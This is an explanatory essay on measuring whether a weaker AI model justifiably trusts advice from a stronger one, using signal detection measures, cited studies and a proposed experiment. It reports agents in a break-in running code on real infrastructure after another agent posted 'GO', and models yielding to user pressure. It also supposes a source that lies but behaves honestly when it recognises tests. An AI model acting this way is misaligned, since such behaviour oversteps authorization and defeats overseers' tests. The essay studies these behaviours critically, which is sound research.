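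A more basic problem with the strict rule is that a receiver that needs help can never learn a new answer from the source. It accepts only answers that match its own, so the source can only make it more confident in those. If the receiver can solve 60% of a set of problems, it will reject the source's correct answers to the other 40%, where it needed help. The rule is stricter than any reductionist view of testimony, because no record of past accuracy could justify taking the source's word.

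Having the receiver commit to its answer first is more useful for detecting disagreement. If the two answers match, the receiver can go ahead with more confidence, as long as the models don't share too many errors. If they differ, the software can send the disagreement to a test, a critic or a rule like the harness's. The developer's probe helps decide what to do next, because the receiver's disagreement deserves much more weight on problems it usually solves.

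### Permission is a separate question

A system may have good reason to believe its advisor and still lack permission to do what the advisor recommends. Robinson and colleagues recount an exchange between OpenAI agents during the Hugging Face break-in. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent concluded that "the GO authorization arrived" and ran the code.

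Under OpenAI's chain of command, text that a model reads through a tool has no authority by default. Under Anthropic's constitution, a model should treat a message from an agent that isn't its operator or user as information, not as an instruction it has to follow. Under either rule, the "GO" message showed only that another agent wanted to go ahead, and it didn't authorize the receiving agent to act.

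These norms determine whom to obey but leave open most of the question of whom to believe. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. Setting default trust by a source's reputation works for a compiler, which treats everyone's code alike, but less well for a stronger language model, whose answers can depend on who is asking. A weaker system may also never notice the evidence that something is wrong.

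The advisor tool combines the two questions in a single prompt. When a developer tells the executor to give advice serious weight, the executor is instructed to believe the advisor, and it would get the same instruction if the developer had chosen a poor one. Anthropic makes a poor choice less likely by restricting which models can be paired, but the restriction is based on the models' general capability, not their record on the task at hand.

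Another agent may report that the operator has approved deleting a customer's old records. If that agent lacks the authority to approve the deletion itself, Anthropic's constitution treats its message only as a report that approval was given. The receiver then has to judge the message as testimony, by how likely it is to be true. When an action can't be undone, the receiver needs to be very confident in the report before acting on it, and the operator's own record of approvals is usually easy to check.

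## How could one test whether its trust is justified?

A small model that gets more questions right when paired with a stronger one isn't necessarily good at deciding what to believe. It would gain just as much by copying every answer the stronger model sent, and it might go on copying if someone replaced that model with a worse one.

### Measuring how far the receiver moves

Psychologists who study how people take advice often measure the *weight of advice*:

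(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight is 0 if the receiver ignores the advice and 1 if it adopts it. If a small model estimates that a job will take 100 minutes, the source estimates 140, and the small model revises its estimate to 130, the weight is 0.75. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the source had estimated 101 and the small model had moved to 103, the weight would be 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of human forecasters, therefore left out cases where the advice and the first estimate differed by less than five units, and cut off ratios below 0 or above 1.

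When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can count how often the receiver switches to the source's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe how much people rely on advice, and that measuring whether they rely on it appropriately is harder. Researchers can get closer by counting changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, but these rates also depend on how often the source is wrong. Suppose a receiver accepts half of the wrong answers that contradict its own correct ones. It will lose 7.5% of its correct answers if the source is wrong 15% of the time and 20% if the source is wrong 40% of the time, even though it behaves the same way with both sources.

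Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, avoid this by looking only at cases where the receiver's first answer differs from the source's. They call the share of correct advice that the receiver then accepts the *hit rate*, *H*, and the share of wrong advice that it accepts the *false-alarm rate*, *F*. Their model comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. The receiver forms an impression of how good each piece of advice is and accepts the advice if the impression exceeds some threshold. Two numbers describe it:

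*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. *Discrimination*, *d′*, is how well the receiver tells right advice from wrong. *Response bias*, *c*, is its general reluctance to accept advice, and is negative if it accepts advice readily.

Berger and colleagues applied this to more than 41,000 decisions by people, including dermatologists looking for skin cancer. When the AI disagreed with them, people accepted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. On these averages, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. Accuracy would rise by 4.5 percentage points, but discrimination would hardly change. The second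 person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a *d′* of about 0.48 and a *c* of −0.31. Most of the gain came from accepting more answers from an AI that was usually right, so accuracy can improve without people getting better at judging when the AI is right.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a receiver answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 600 right by itself. The source gets 850 right, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 510 questions, only the source on 340, only the receiver on 90, and neither on 60. The receiver can gain up to 340 correct answers by accepting good corrections and lose up to 90 by accepting bad ones.

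| What the receiver does | Good corrections accepted | Bad corrections accepted | Right answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the source | 0% | 0% | 600 | none | – |
| Copies the source | 100% | 100% | 850 | none | – |
| Selects fairly well | 90% | 50% | 861 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Selects less well | 80% | 50% | 827 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Selects less well, but accepts more | 97.7% | 87.7% | 853 | 0.84 | −1.58 |
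| Selects perfectly | 100% | 0% | 940 | perfect | – |

The receiver that gets 827 right has some ability to judge advice, but it scores lower than one that copies blindly. To beat copying, a receiver must reject bad corrections at more than 3.8 times (340/90) the rate at which it rejects good ones. Without getting any better at telling good advice from bad, this receiver could get 853 right by accepting advice more readily, so its low score is partly due to rejecting too much advice.

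Accuracy is also a poor way to detect good judgment. The receiver that gets 861 right beats copying by only 11 questions in 1,000, which could easily be luck, since the standard error of that difference is about 9. But it accepts 90% of good corrections and only 50% of bad ones, a gap of about seven standard errors. A developer can therefore use 1,000 questions to show that the receiver tells good corrections from bad ones, but would need around 5,000 to have a good chance of showing that this improves its score.

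The formula for *d′* assumes that the receiver's impressions of right and wrong advice vary equally. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this assumption did not hold for language models' confidence in factual answers. A tester can avoid the assumption by asking the receiver for probabilities and calculating how often it gives a right claim a higher probability than a wrong one. *Beyond Belief* (2026) used this measure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, to test ways of protecting models from misinformation. Several of the added messages made Llama-3.1-8B more sceptical but changed its discrimination by less than 0.005. A plain warning improved Gemma-2-27B's discrimination by 0.061.

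### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use what they know about a source. They wrote 500 scenarios in which reports conflict, for instance about where something is. In the main comparison, one source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each of 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report the model supported. They then swapped the two records and asked again. Other versions varied the quality of the evidence, whether two reports came from separate observations, and the order of the text.

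| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping the records | Evidence quality | Independent evidence | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

The last four columns show by how many percentage points each change shifted the model's choices, in either direction. All five models could identify the better source, but only GPT-6 Sol always sided with it. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depended far more on which report came first in the text.

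Zhang and colleagues don't score these choices as right or wrong, because the scenarios leave the truth open. In the swap, if nothing else favours either report and the records are taken at face value, the better source's report has a 7/8 chance of being true. An ideal receiver would therefore choose it every time and score 100, but so would a receiver that gave it only a 51% chance. The test shows which facts influence a model, but a test of justified trust would also have to measure how probable the model thinks each report is.

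A receiver that ignores a source's record may start using it if the prompt is changed. When the researchers restated the relevant facts in Qwen3.5-27B's prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. It reached 64.4 points when they organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. The effect stayed below 1 point for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B with every prompt, so a developer would have to test whether changing the prompt works on their particular receiver.

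### Telling a correction from pressure

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured discrimination in seven language models directly. For each model, they collected up to 150 questions it consistently got right and up to 150 it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to each question in the first set and the right answer to each in the second. The user insisted, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument. The researchers also had the user just ask the model to double-check, to see how often it would change its answer anyway.

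The two GPT-6 models were best at telling right users from wrong ones, with a *d′* between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a *d′* below 0.9 and gave in readily. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. When the user cited a textbook, five of the seven models gave in more readily and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though the textbook was real whenever the user was right and invented whenever the user was wrong.

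Basta and colleagues also tried telling models to change an answer only if the change survived a re-check. When the user claimed authority, Llama then gave in to wrong users 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it also accepted correct answers only 38% of the time instead of 99%. Reporting only the first result would have made the instruction look like a great success.

Since the user gave no arguments, a model could discriminate only by going over the question again or by recognising the real textbooks. A receiver too weak to do either would have a *d′* near zero on this test, but it might still be justified in believing a source with an excellent record. So a low *d′* within one source's answers doesn't by itself show that trust is unjustified. The tester must also find out whether the receiver trusts reliable sources more than unreliable ones.

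### Directions that contradict the map

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested whether bad advice still does harm when the receiver has all the information it needs. Three models moved step by step through 96 maps, looking for a target worth 1 point. Each map also had a decoy worth 0.7. In three of the five conditions, a model saw only its immediate surroundings and got either no advice, a route to the target, or a route to the decoy. In the other two, it saw every connection and reward and got either no advice or the route to the decoy. Each model made 192 attempts under all five conditions.

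With the whole map visible, Command A reached the target 136 times without advice and 100 times with the misleading route. GPT-4.1-mini's successes fell from 153 to 127. The models had enough moves to follow the bad route to its end and still reach the target. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ran out of room to answer when it saw the whole map, so those results are little evidence about trust. All three models are old.

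Without the no-advice condition, these results would make Command A look dangerously gullible. When it saw only its surroundings, it succeeded 179 times with good directions, 38 times with none, and 22 times with bad ones, so most of the difference between good and bad directions came from the good advice helping. The harm from bad directions also depended on whether the bad route started in the same direction as the good one. With the whole map visible, misleading routes cut Command A's success rate by 45 percentage points when they started in a different direction, but raised it by 7 points when they started in the same direction.

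### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these tests shows whether a weaker model trusts a stronger one to the right degree and for the right reasons. To find out, an experimenter would need questions with known answers and would have to vary four things independently:

- **Real ability.** One source is right 65% of the time and another 85%, as measured on similar questions beforehand.
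- **Stated ability.** Each message comes with an accuracy figure, which is sometimes false. Some figures come from the developer through a channel that the source can't write to, and others are in the source's own text. The experimenter tells the receiver how reliable each kind of figure is, since otherwise believing a false one might be perfectly reasonable.
- **Sincerity.** An honest source is right on 85% of questions. Another has a hidden interest in a quarter of the questions. It is right on 55% of those and 95% of the rest, which also averages 85%. If the averages differed, a receiver that noticed only accuracy might appear to have noticed the lying.
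- **Shared training.** One source comes from the receiver's own model family and another, equally accurate, does not.

With two levels of each factor, there are 16 combinations, so asking 1,000 questions per combination takes 16,000 exchanges per receiver. Earlier studies have tried parts of this design. Robinson and colleagues varied whether a real adviser was helpful or malicious, and Kumaran and colleagues varied the stated accuracy of an invented one. Kumaran and colleagues also told the receiver that the adviser had trained on exactly the same data, but their Bayesian calculation didn't allow for shared errors. An experiment could measure the effect of shared training data by varying how much of it the adviser and receiver have in common.

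The experimenter would first measure the receiver's probabilities in a separate conversation, so that its earlier answers don't influence how it responds to the source. Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's unaided answers 48 times per problem, using half to choose the problems and half to measure ability, so that a run of bad luck would not make a problem look harder than it is. After each message, the experimenter would compare the change in the receiver's log-odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the source's message should multiply the receiver's odds by 27, and the receiver's confidence rises from 20% to 60%. Its odds have risen sixfold, so its log-odds have changed by log 6 / log 27, or about 54%, of the required amount.

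Under the Bayesian benchmark, a receiver should be less reassured when a stronger model with shared training agrees with it, and more worried about its own answer when that model disagrees. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose shared training leaves both models as accurate as before but makes them both wrong on 120 questions instead of 60. When they agree, they are now right 83% of the time instead of 89%. When they disagree, the source is right 90% of the time instead of 79%. A receiver that trusted related models more in both cases, or less in both, would get one of them wrong.

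### What would count for each view of trust

To test default trust, the experimenter would use sources with no track record and no stated accuracy. If the receiver's confidence rose after the first message, that would show that it trusts by default, but not that it should. To test whether it should, the experimenter could vary the share of unreliable sources without telling the receiver. Default trust would gain support if the receiver stayed accurate because it noticed defeaters and withdrew its trust. If it did well only when most sources were reliable, a reductionist could reply that the developer had needed evidence of their reliability all along.

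If the receiver's trust is earned, its confidence in a source should follow the source's record. To test this, an experimenter could let the receiver see which answers turn out right, then secretly replace the source with a worse one under the same name. The receiver should lose confidence about as fast as Bayes' rule implies, and the source's claims about its own accuracy should make little difference. If the receiver stayed as confident as before, its trust would depend on the name.

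To test preemption, the experimenter could compare the receiver's final answers with simple copying. The receiver that got 827 right would do better by copying than by using its own judgment, as the track-record argument predicts. But it could get 853 right by accepting more advice, so its own reasons contain some useful information. Preemption would have stronger support if no way of combining the receiver's view with the source's beat the source alone, which could well happen when the source is much stronger and has seen all of the receiver's evidence. The experimenter should also give the receiver a relevant fact that the source lacks, since a receiver that ignored it would be deferring too much even by Grundmann's standard.

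### What such a test could miss

A source may behave well only when it is being tested. If it lies in answer to 20% of real questions but recognises nine tests in ten and answers those honestly, a tester will see it lie in only 2% of tests. Tests are harder to recognise if they are hidden among real work, or if a random sample of real answers is checked afterwards, however much work that takes. The experiment has a related weakness, because its insincere source lies on instruction. A source that learned to mislead during training might do it more subtly, so a receiver that catches the instructed liar may not catch it.

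Receivers may recognise tests too. In Basta and colleagues' study, the GPT-6 models gave in less often when the user's wording was more forceful. That could be good judgment, or the models may have detected the test. A test in which half of all corrections are wrong also looks unlike ordinary work with a good source, so a model that doubts corrections in the test may still accept them too readily elsewhere. An experimenter can vary how often the source is wrong and check whether the receiver's trust changes to match, preferably in conversations copied from real use.

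The hardest cases are questions whose answers nobody can check yet. Testers can approximate them with questions that only the receiver can't check, such as a forecast that has already come true or a theorem whose proof they withhold. They can then make the questions harder and see whether the receiver's trust stays close to the Bayesian benchmark. However, doing this doesn't show that the source will be as accurate or as honest about a drug's safety over twenty years. Testers can still check, without knowing the answer, whether the receiver becomes less confident as the questions get further from anything on the source's record. A receiver that trusts the source as much about the drug as about a failing software test is relying on a record that doesn't cover the drug question.
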